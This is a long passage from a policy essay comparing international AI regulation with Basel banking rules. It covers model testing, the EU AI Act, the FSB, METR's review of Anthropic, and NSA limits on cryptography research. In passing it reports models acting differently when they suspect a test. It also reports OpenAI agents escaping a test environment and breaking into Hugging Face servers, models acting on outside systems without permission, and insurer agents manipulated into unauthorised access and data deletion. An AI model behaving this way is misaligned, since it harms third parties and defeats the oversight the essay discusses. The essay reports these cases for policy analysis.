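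A further difficulty is that a model may behave differently when something in its instructions suggests that it is being tested, so the results could be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. Banking has no real equivalent, because although bank managers may try to mislead an auditor, an audit does not change how likely a loan is to default. NAAIMES advises testers to report any case in which a model writes that it may be in a test. But a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, and measuring this is an open research problem.

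Even an accurate score can be hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that passing doesn't establish that a model is dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions well might still be little help to an amateur trying to make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of what non-experts can do. But a failed test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough and the model performed as well as it could.

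The researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe, much as a bank has to show that it has enough capital. The rule would also stop developers from benefiting when a test is inconclusive. However, Britain's AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe, so a strict version of the rule might block every advanced model.

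For now, a single minimum score would give a false impression of precision. Governments could agree more easily on which tests to run, who should run them and what records to keep. They could then report results in a few broad bands, with written reasons, and accept that officials will sometimes disagree about borderline cases.

AI rules should also require some protections regardless of how a model scores on tests. Bank capital absorbs losses even when the risk weights are wrong, so the first Basel Accord did some good despite its crude measurements. A test score gives no protection by itself, but rules on guarding a model against theft, or on how quickly a developer must be able to shut it down, would still help if the tests missed something.

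### Market access

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the pressure that the United States and Britain put on foreign banks in 1987. It applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Developers of such models must evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks and report serious incidents.

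The Code of Practice, which the EU finalised in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act also binds companies that don't sign. Under the Act, the European Commission can demand that a developer withdraw a model from the market and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers over general-purpose models.

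The Code could also give the network's advice legal force. It requires evaluations to be reproducible and to measure what they are supposed to measure, in conditions that resemble real use. The network's guide explains how to do much of this, so European officials could use it to judge whether a company's tests were good enough. Fort notes that voluntary technical standards often become binding when lawmakers refer to them in regulation.

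The EU has a large market, but its position is weaker than that of the United States and Britain in 1987 because most frontier developers are based elsewhere. A developer that dislikes the rules can delay releasing a model in Europe or withhold it, leaving European businesses without access. The threat of exclusion from the European market works only while that market is worth more to the developer than the cost of complying.

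The Act also does little to regulate the internal models that Mehta's scheme covers, although some of its duties apply while a developer is preparing a model for the market. A bank cannot escape its capital requirement by lending only to itself, but an AI company can get great value from a model it never releases.

### Computing power and insurance

Computing power may be easier to control than the models themselves. Training a frontier model requires many specialised chips from a few suppliers, which makes computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a phrase Scholefield and colleagues quote from earlier research. Officials can estimate how many operations a training run needs, and countries that dominate the chip supply can refuse to sell chips to anyone who rejects the rules. Only a few governments can do this, and doing it gives other countries a reason to build their own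 chip industries.

The number of operations used to train a model is also the closest thing AI has to a common measure, but governments have already set different thresholds. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reporting at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ would have fallen under the European rule but not the American one. A vetoed California bill also used 10²⁶.

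More computing has tended to produce more capable models, but this is only an observed pattern. Researchers also disagree about whether to count computing used after the main training run or while a model is answering. A computing threshold therefore works better as a first filter for deciding which developers must undergo testing than as a measure of how dangerous their models are.

Insurance could in principle put a price on risk, which the tests do not. If the law made AI companies liable for harm and required them to insure against it, insurers would have a reason to inspect models and charge careless developers more. This could work for harms that happen often enough for insurers to learn from claims, such as leaks of customers' data or faulty software.

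Insurance would be much less useful for catastrophes. Insurers have no record of past AI disasters from which to calculate a premium, and the worst losses could exceed their total assets. Companies might also expect the government to pay, and so buy as little cover as the law allowed. An insurer that expected a government rescue would have less reason to look closely at the largest risks, as did the agencies that rated Japanese banks in the 1980s.

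### What the FSB's practices on AI reach

The FSB has started to address AI, but mainly its use by banks and insurers. In June 2026 it published a consultation report with twelve "sound practices" for financial institutions. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, by Freas, Werry and Simon, summarises them for companies. For example, a firm should have a board-approved AI strategy, keep a list of its AI systems, test them continuously and make sure that people oversee important decisions.

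In one of the report's case studies, a midsize bank used AI to draft loan proposals and cut the time for a first draft from more than a day to 15 minutes. But the tool extracted financial data correctly only about 80% of the time, so staff still had to check its work. The FSB's practices address the risk that a bank will lose money or treat a customer badly because it trusted a system too much.

The practices affect AI developers only through their customers. The twelfth practice calls for firms to examine their AI suppliers, negotiate protections in contracts and plan how to switch suppliers. Banks told the FSB that they often know little about a supplier's training data or how it uses the bank's own information, although the bank remains legally accountable for the results. If many large banks insisted on better information, suppliers might provide it.

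A bank has no reason to check whether its supplier's model could help someone design a weapon, and usually couldn't check anyway. The bank's supervisor can tell it to stop using the model but can't make the developer change the model. Thieves who copied the model could misuse it even if no bank had ever bought it. Bank supervisors also deal with other suppliers, such as companies that run banks' computer systems, but their main concern is still the bank.

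Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, raised a related objection in its *Response to Consultation*. It argued that the practices are a voluntary "menu" for individual firms, so they cannot deal with risks that arise when many firms use similar models and react to events in the same way. It wants supervisors to monitor how far the financial system depends on a few models and suppliers. Such monitoring is close to the FSB's traditional work, and FSB members could do it without new authority over AI companies.

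In its August letter to G20 ministers, the FSB went further than the June practices by calling for responsible release of the models themselves. The finance ministries on the FSB can raise this with their governments, but someone other than a bank supervisor would have to enforce it.

### Published peer review

The AI network could not grade its members' rules as the Basel Committee does, because most of them have no binding rules to grade.

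It could review how well its members test models. In the 2024 exercise, the institutes did this on a small scale by publishing their scores side by side and explaining the differences. A second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australia's Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third, on AI agents, covered data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity (Australia's Department of Industry, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The United States does not appear among the participants in the second or third exercise, although it has worked with Britain on other testing research.

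Such reviews depend on publication. In June 2026, American officials told the US centre to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House has also withheld the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. Other governments cannot learn from American tests, or find mistakes in them, without seeing the results.

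Some secrecy is justified, because a full report on a model's ability to help make weapons could be dangerous. The network could show such reports to reviewers from other institutes and publish only a grade. The Basel experience suggests that grades would get careless mistakes corrected, but would not change the policy of a government determined to protect its own companies.

### A permanent secretariat

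A secretariat would be the cheapest feature to copy, although even the FSB's small one costs more than the US centre's entire budget. The AI network has no equivalent of the Bank for International Settlements to house and pay for a secretariat. Instead, Britain has coordinated the network since December 2025.

This arrangement works as long as Britain pays for a large institute and wants to coordinate. But Britain is also a member with its own policies and AI industry, and a new government could lose interest. A small office funded by several members would be more stable. It could store the results of joint tests, protect secret question sets and continue the work when a member's priorities changed.

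National governments would still bear most of the cost, as they do in finance. An AI secretariat would need support from well-staffed institutes, and the US centre is currently in a weak position to provide it.

### Revision over decades

The Basel Committee took 16 years to replace its first Accord with its second, which would be too slow for AI rules. Fort notes that international technical standards usually come up for revision about every five years, though a committee may start sooner. Some researchers want computing thresholds reviewed every couple of months, and Miotti and Wasil propose a treaty under which countries would meet at least once a year to review them.

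The network has been quicker than the early Basel Committee, but it is still behind the technology. It published its first guide, on automated tests of models, 20 months after it was founded. By then many companies had already moved on to agents, which the network's members plan to deal with next.

Governments can revise a rule faster if they separate the parts that need a political agreement from the parts that don't. The EU's AI Act fixes developers' duties but lets the Commission change the computing threshold. Similarly, a bank can move up or down the FSB's yearly list of the largest banks without anyone renegotiating the surcharge. An AI body could update its list of tests and covered companies, perhaps every few months, and leave the companies' basic duties unchanged for years.

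## Does it matter that AI companies hold most of the expertise?

Banks know more about their own risks than their supervisors do, but they must answer their supervisors' questions. Most governments can look inside an AI company only as far as the company lets them. This difference in legal power probably matters more than the difference in knowledge, because even a small team of outsiders with access can learn a lot about an AI company.

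### What supervisors can demand

American law lets examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. In 2024 the OCC had about 3,500 employees and a budget of roughly $1.2 billion, which it raises from fees on banks rather than from Congress. Congress also lets the banking agencies pay higher salaries than most of the federal government, which helps them keep experienced examiners.

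At the largest banks, examiners work on site all year. In May 2012 the *New York Times* reported that about 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and 70 OCC staff worked inside JPMorgan Chase. None of them worked in the investment office that was then running up a loss of more than $6 billion on derivatives. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors found many of the problems, but nobody made the bank fix them in time. It had 31 open warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review.

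Independent funding protects a supervisor from an angry legislature, but its own leaders can still decide to supervise less and cut staff. Barr wrote in his March 2026 dissent that the Federal Reserve had cut its supervisory staff by over 30%. Bowman had told employees in October 2025 that the board's own supervision division would shrink from nearly 500 people to about 350.

The public bodies that deal with frontier AI are much smaller, and most have no right to demand anything.

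| Body | Size | Who pays | Can it demand information from companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (banks) | About 3,500 staff in 2024 | Banks, through fees | Yes |
| EU AI Office | About 125 staff in 2025 | The EU budget | Yes, about models for the EU market |
| British AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff in 2025; about $80 million a year | Government | No |
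| American testing centre | $10 million a year | Government | No |

These bodies find it hard to grow because AI companies pay much more. In 2025 the British institute advertised technical jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000, and the ordinary American federal pay scale ended just below $200,000. Leading AI companies often advertised research jobs at more than $300,000, not counting shares. Some people will accept less for public service, but a government that needs several hundred experts cannot rely on that.

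The EU has the strongest legal position. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and test the model, either itself or through independent experts. It can also ask for access to the source code and fine a developer that refuses. But only some of the AI Office's staff work on safety, and the Act hardly covers models that a company uses only for its own research.

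Britain relies on developers' goodwill for access to their models. The institute "maintains strong relationships" with developers and tests the most capable models before their release, according to *USA*, a written question and answer in the British Parliament (Reed and Elmore, 2026). This has given it earlier access than many regulators get. But a developer could end the arrangement, and would be most tempted to when it expected bad results.

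### METR's work at Anthropic

METR, an outside non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how much AI is speeding up an AI company's own research, which only the company can observe directly. In results published on 5 November 2026, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025.

METR's project was small. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, held about fifteen interviews and did the work of about two and a half full-time people. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

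METR's main public evidence was an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but stressed how unsure it was.

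In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that someone who saw only released models could still claim that, apart from one jump, progress had continued at its old rate. Anthropic's internal scores for unreleased models made that claim much harder to defend. METR also saw forecasts for a future model and data on how Anthropic trained its models and how much computing each stage used.

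Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

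METR also compared Anthropic's public claims with its private ones. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one indicator. It suggested that calling the result roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

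The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a government that had only the public report would have had little reason to ask further questions. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

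This was METR's second criticism of the company's reasoning that year. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the sample size and to how the company had framed the questions. Spotting these faults took skill in research methods more than inside knowledge of how to train a frontier model, and public bodies can hire people with that skill.

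### Who may read the full report?

The redactions led to a dispute with the British Parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report on 27 November. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused a week later. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) says that the company broadly agrees with METR's conclusions and accepts that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

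Byrne replied by letter the same day (Byrne 2026, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). He accepted that there is a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but pointed out that Anthropic could show them to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. In the United States, the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the company, and Mowshowitz supports the idea.

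Anthropic's concern is reasonable. If the missing pages explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them would help every competitor, including careless ones. Every additional reader also makes a leak more likely. But bank supervisors routinely handle similar secrets. American bank examination reports are confidential, and a bank may not publish its own. The public therefore learns less from a bank examination than it did from METR's report, but a public authority has read the full examination report and can act on what it finds.

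### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees willing to speak frankly. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports the researchers' different account and the company's reply. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a group of the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and said the company gave him no further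 details.

Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had dismissed the three of them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

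Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who reveals secrets, even to an evaluator it invited. But the researchers also warned that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety. If they are right, future evaluators will learn less from interviews.

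Bank employees who report wrongdoing have more protection than AI company employees. American law forbids a bank to dismiss someone for telling a federal banking agency about a possible breach of the law. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects some safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. It does not protect reports to private evaluators such as METR, so employees who want its protection when reporting outside the company have to go to officials, who may know less about the subject than METR does.

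### Would companies write an AI committee's rules?

Critics of the Basel method could reasonably expect a similar committee for AI to serve the industry. Its members would need to define dangerous abilities, choose tests and set thresholds. The companies would have most of the relevant data and many of the people who understood it, so officials would tend to start from the companies' definitions. Dozens of countries might then put the agreed text into law, including any mistaken assumptions in it. A country that corrected a mistake alone would be departing from the standard.

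Fort describes existing technical standards bodies as mostly industry-led, and says a standards process has to balance wide participation against the danger of capture by industry. Fort favours AI safety institutes partly because they are government bodies with their own technical experts. They also do not depend on selling standards for income, whereas the International Organization for Standardization partly does.

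Even when governments hire AI experts, those experts can leave for AI companies. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, raised one such case in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which spends public money on research, much of it involving AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". Bank supervisors often move to banks too, but banking agencies are large enough to replace them. An AI institute with a hundred specialists could lose much of its knowledge of one subject if three or four people left.

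The experience of banking is also somewhat reassuring. Large banks knew more than their supervisors during the Basel II talks, yet they did not get everything they wanted. Outsiders also have the advantage of being able to compare banks, which is how economists caught German banks underestimating their risks.

An AI body with access to several companies could make similar comparisons. It could give the same research task to each company's unreleased models, or check whether one company reported fewer incidents than others with similar systems. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is better placed than either company to compare them. But if each company can redact its own data, METR may be unable to publish the comparison or show it to a government.

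Some useful rules need no estimate from the company. Officials can require protection against theft, prompt reports of incidents or a fixed notice period before a release, and inspectors can check whether the company complied. A rule about the speed of AI research would be harder to apply. If the law had required extra safeguards once AI progress at a company reached twice its earlier rate, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic had reached that threshold, even with exceptional access. Its best estimate was about 2 times the earlier rate, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

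### Evaluators inside companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how the company trained its models. Amodei cited the supervisors who work alongside bank employees as a precedent.

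Anthropic made this commitment without waiting for its competitors. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate and need enough expertise to know how tests can go wrong. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and had signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to use independent auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR evaluators received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

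Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is not enough. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every system and what staff do when they see something worrying. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. Apollo wants to work as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound. Bank supervisors similarly review how a bank approves loans while those loans are still outstanding.

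In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and measures to slow the most advanced development. The plan would let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. An inspector could easily check the length of the wait, but someone would first have to decide which models were "much stronger".

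### Is this regulatory capture?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Critics make two such accusations against Amodei's ideas: that the rules would protect Anthropic's business, and that the evaluators would depend on the company they were supposed to check.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made a version of the first accusation in response to the September essay. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. He also noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was about to sell shares to the public.

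A compulsory wait could help the leading company. Suppose one company builds a much stronger model in January and its closest rival builds one in April. If each has to wait 90 days, the first can use its model for research in April and the second in July, so the leader stays three months ahead. Without the rule, the rival could catch up by skipping safety checks. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated slowing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But the leader would also have to wait before using its best model to extend its lead. The rule is also meant to stop companies from gaining by being careless, so the commercial benefit does not make it a bad rule, though it is a reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the details.

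The second accusation is stronger. The blogger SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is nothing like a bank supervisor. METR has about 35 employees and accepts free use of AI models from the companies it evaluates, and Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies.

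The number of evaluators is the weakest part of this criticism. In 2012, JPMorgan had roughly 260,000 employees and 110 resident examiners, or one examiner for about every 2,400 employees. If Anthropic has 5,000 employees, it has one METR evaluator for about every 830. But the examiners could call on thousands of colleagues at their agencies, while METR has few extra people to send.

After Gyges wrote in September, METR published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, which is good evidence that METR can reach its own conclusions. The redactions support Gyges's point about authority, because METR could not publish its best evidence and had no power to order the company to change anything. Resident bank examiners have such powers and sometimes still defer to the bank. David Beim, a business professor, found in a 2009 review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that its supervisors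 had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

A government could give outside evaluators legal backing without hiring hundreds of experts itself. British bank supervisors can already order a bank to pay for an independent expert's report, decide who is acceptable as the expert, and read the result in full. With similar powers over AI companies, a regulator could appoint METR or Apollo and see a company's secrets without revealing them to its competitors. The EU's power to appoint independent experts comes close to this for models on the European market. Elsewhere, it would take new legislation, and the regulator would still need enough specialists of its own to understand and challenge the report.

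## Can AI rules be agreed without a crisis?

Legislators seldom give regulators new power over a profitable industry until something goes badly wrong. Most international standards that made banks hold more capital followed a failure that was costly, widely seen and survivable. AI has had no such failure, so a sceptic can argue that governments will not agree on rules that AI companies would find expensive.

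### How far the objection holds

The claim that banking rules need a crisis is true of capital rules but not of everything the Basel Committee did. The failure of Herstatt, a small bank, was enough to prompt the creation of the Committee and the Concordat, and Basel II needed no crisis in most member countries because the largest banks wanted it. The objection therefore applies to rules that cost companies money.

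AI accidents have so far cost little by the standards of banking. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that models acted against outside systems without permission during security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI called its agents' break-in at Hugging Face a "warning shot", according to *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026). But no large company failed, and no government had to pay for a rescue. By contrast, in 1982 the largest American banks stood to lose more than all their capital.

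A trigger also has to alarm the governments whose agreement the rule requires. If Singer is right that an international rule needs a shock in several leading countries at once, an accident that alarmed the US and British governments but not China's would do little to bring about a rule that depends on China.

Banking crises are survivable largely because the loss is money, which a central bank can lend and a government can borrow. Nobody can recall a dangerous AI model once thieves have copied it, and a weapon built with its help could kill many people before any committee met. But some AI disasters would be survivable, such as a cyberattack that shut several large banks for a week. The attack would be expensive and obvious, but the banks would eventually reopen.

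Such an attack might still lead to rules about the wrong thing, because governments tend to regulate whatever has just failed, which in this case would be the banks' defences. Rules made after a crash in AI companies' share prices would have even less to do with model safety. According to a summary by Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, warned in his August letter to the G20 that AI companies and large cloud providers were investing more in each other, which could spread a shock across markets. After a crash, finance ministries would probably tighten rules on borrowing and disclosure, and might hesitate to burden AI companies that were already struggling. Ho found a similar reluctance among countries that had been through banking crises, which were less likely to apply the 1988 Accord.

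### What the FSB's warnings changed

Anthropic unveiled a model called Mythos in April 2026. It was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company kept it from the public, according to Euronews (2026). The FSB began collecting what its members knew about the model.

Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, heads the FSB committee that monitors risks. *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic's Mythos*, in Claims Journal, quotes him as saying, "There is no immediate cyber attack, there is no immediate crisis." He promised to share the available information so that all members could work from the same facts. Officials worried that financial systems outside the United States were at a disadvantage because they had little access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The FSB could pass on what its members had learned but had no power to get them access to the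 model.

The FSB's decision-making body, the Plenary, discussed frontier AI in London on 1 June. Afterwards, the FSB (2026) named frontier AI and the conflict in the Middle East as two new developments that complicated the risks to the financial system. It added that rushing to repair software flaws could also cause problems. But when the FSB (2026) published its draft AI practices for banks and insurers later that month, it said it had not designed them for the recent risks from frontier models, though some would help.

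In August, Bailey went further and wrote that many jurisdictions had no protocols for managing how companies develop and release frontier models, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*. *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) quotes his warning, from the two-page letter, that the risks "will not respect national borders". A central banker was now asking governments to deal with the models as well as the banks that use them.

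Bailey wrote in his letter that safe release "should in my view be a priority", which was his own opinion and not a promise by the FSB's members. The FSB was still looking at what steps it could take "within its mandate and expertise". The letter gave no one a task or a deadline, whereas the G20 leaders had given the Basel Committee both in 2009.

The American government controlled the release of the AI model Mythos and at one point restricted it to US nationals, as the journalist Phoebe Seers reported. This may have made the model harder to misuse, but it also made it harder for foreign supervisors to learn what risks their banks faced.

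By October the FSB's published plans were again about banks. Basar (2026) reports in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* that Bailey wrote to ministers before their 15 October meeting to introduce the final AI practices, and that the FSB's 2027 agenda included the safe adoption of AI across the financial system.

The final practices, which remain voluntary, pay more attention to AI agents than the draft did. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes how a large life insurer tested its agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files.

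The FSB worked quickly on its practices for adopting AI. It published the draft on 10 June, according to its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), and allowed six weeks for comments, less than half the Basel Committee's normal 90 days. It finished about four months after publishing the draft. But the United States, which held the G20 presidency, had asked for the practices, and they did not require anyone to spend money.

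These warnings made frontier AI a regular subject for the world's finance ministries, but they led to less than Herstatt's failure did. Eight months after Mythos appeared, the FSB's members had not agreed who was responsible for frontier AI or set up a new committee for it.

### The alarm over encryption

The American government reacted much more strongly when AI threatened its own secrets. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new encryption standards that should withstand quantum computers. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that outside cryptographers found the work interesting but no threat to encryption now in use.

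The alarm came from separate, unpublished results. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, said in a joint statement with two other US cybersecurity bodies that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption already in use. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). But the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. A day later the US standards agency, NIST (2026), gave businesses and public bodies similar advice.

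The *New York Times* reported that the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic, some weeks earlier, to pause their work on cryptography and leave any further research to a small team in close contact with the agency. Neither side had confirmed this, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

The NSA was considering wider restrictions by 6 December, according to two people quoted in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Soghoian lists security clearances for researchers and a "first look" at their findings for the NSA. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that officials might also limit how far commercial AI users can search for weaknesses in encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the effort to "a secret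 regulatory regime".

If these reports are right, a government restricted frontier research within weeks and without a public disaster. This is good evidence that governments can act without a catastrophe, but weaker evidence that they could agree on international rules. The NSA had an unusually direct interest, and it dealt with two American companies in private. A pause at those companies does not bind a developer in China, and other governments cannot adopt restrictions they have not seen.

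Soghoian thinks telling the companies to stop is unwise and will not work. He also complains that officials have not said which kinds of encryption are affected, so organisations have to plan from rumours. A crisis can therefore produce quick action that outsiders cannot judge to be right or wrong.

### What a Basel-length process would mean

The next table shows what would happen if a trigger came at the start of 2027 and governments then moved as fast as they did on earlier financial agreements.

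| Precedent | Agreed text | Due in full |
|---|---|---|
| Concordat | 2028 | No deadline |
| Basel III, first part | 2029 | 2038 |
| Basel I | 2033 | 2037 |
| Basel III, second part | 2036 | 2047 |

Governments would probably miss some of the later dates. In October 2025, about 17 years after Lehman failed, the FSB (2025) reported that members had still not fully carried out the reforms the G20 had agreed.

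The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects much faster change. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), every contributing forecaster thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless progress was deliberately and substantially slowed. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research.

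On that forecast, a process as quick as the Concordat would produce a text only after AI had begun to replace the people who build it. A process as quick as the first part of Basel III, the fastest of the capital rules, would produce one a year later, and the rules would not apply in full until 2038. Even if AI reached that point five years later than forecast, negotiators working at the speed of Basel I would not yet have agreed on a text. Only measures that governments could take within months would be in time, such as national orders, agreements among a few companies or rules already drafted. But because the forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, a modest early agreement to slow down could give governments time to negotiate a better one.

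Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence.

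If they are right, a text agreed in 2033 could still be useful. Hospitals, courts and employers would still be working out how to use AI, and officials would have years of smaller failures to learn from. A rule written then might also use the right measures. But Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan do not recommend waiting. They want institutions to reform, and they describe society's ability to withstand AI's harms as the most neglected defence.

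How much time governments have therefore depends on the kind of harm. Poor medical decisions by AI can spread only as fast as hospitals adopt it, so a slow process might keep up. A hacker needs only one capable model and does not have to wait for institutions to change how they work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan themselves see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Breaking into a computer is a checkable task, because the attempt either works or fails. Even if they are right about the economy as a whole, a Basel-length process would probably be too slow for cyberattacks.

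### The case for waiting

Governments have respectable reasons to wait for a crisis. Officials would learn from it what they need to prevent, which they can now only guess. A detailed bank rule written in 1974 might have dealt mainly with currency speculation, because that had ruined Herstatt. A crisis would also weaken companies' resistance to rules. Without one, governments might get only rules that large companies like, as they did with Basel II.

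The first serious AI disaster might be impossible to reverse. After a banking crisis, a country can put new capital into its banks and write better rules, but it cannot bring back people who die in an epidemic that someone started with an AI model's help.

Rules written in fear can also be bad. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, so members had little time to examine it. The act gave the government wide surveillance powers, some of which the Justice Department had wanted for years. After an AI disaster, frightened governments might also withhold what they knew, as American officials have done with the encryption discoveries.

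### Drafting before a crisis

Governments can draft AI rules before a crisis and adopt them when one makes that politically possible.

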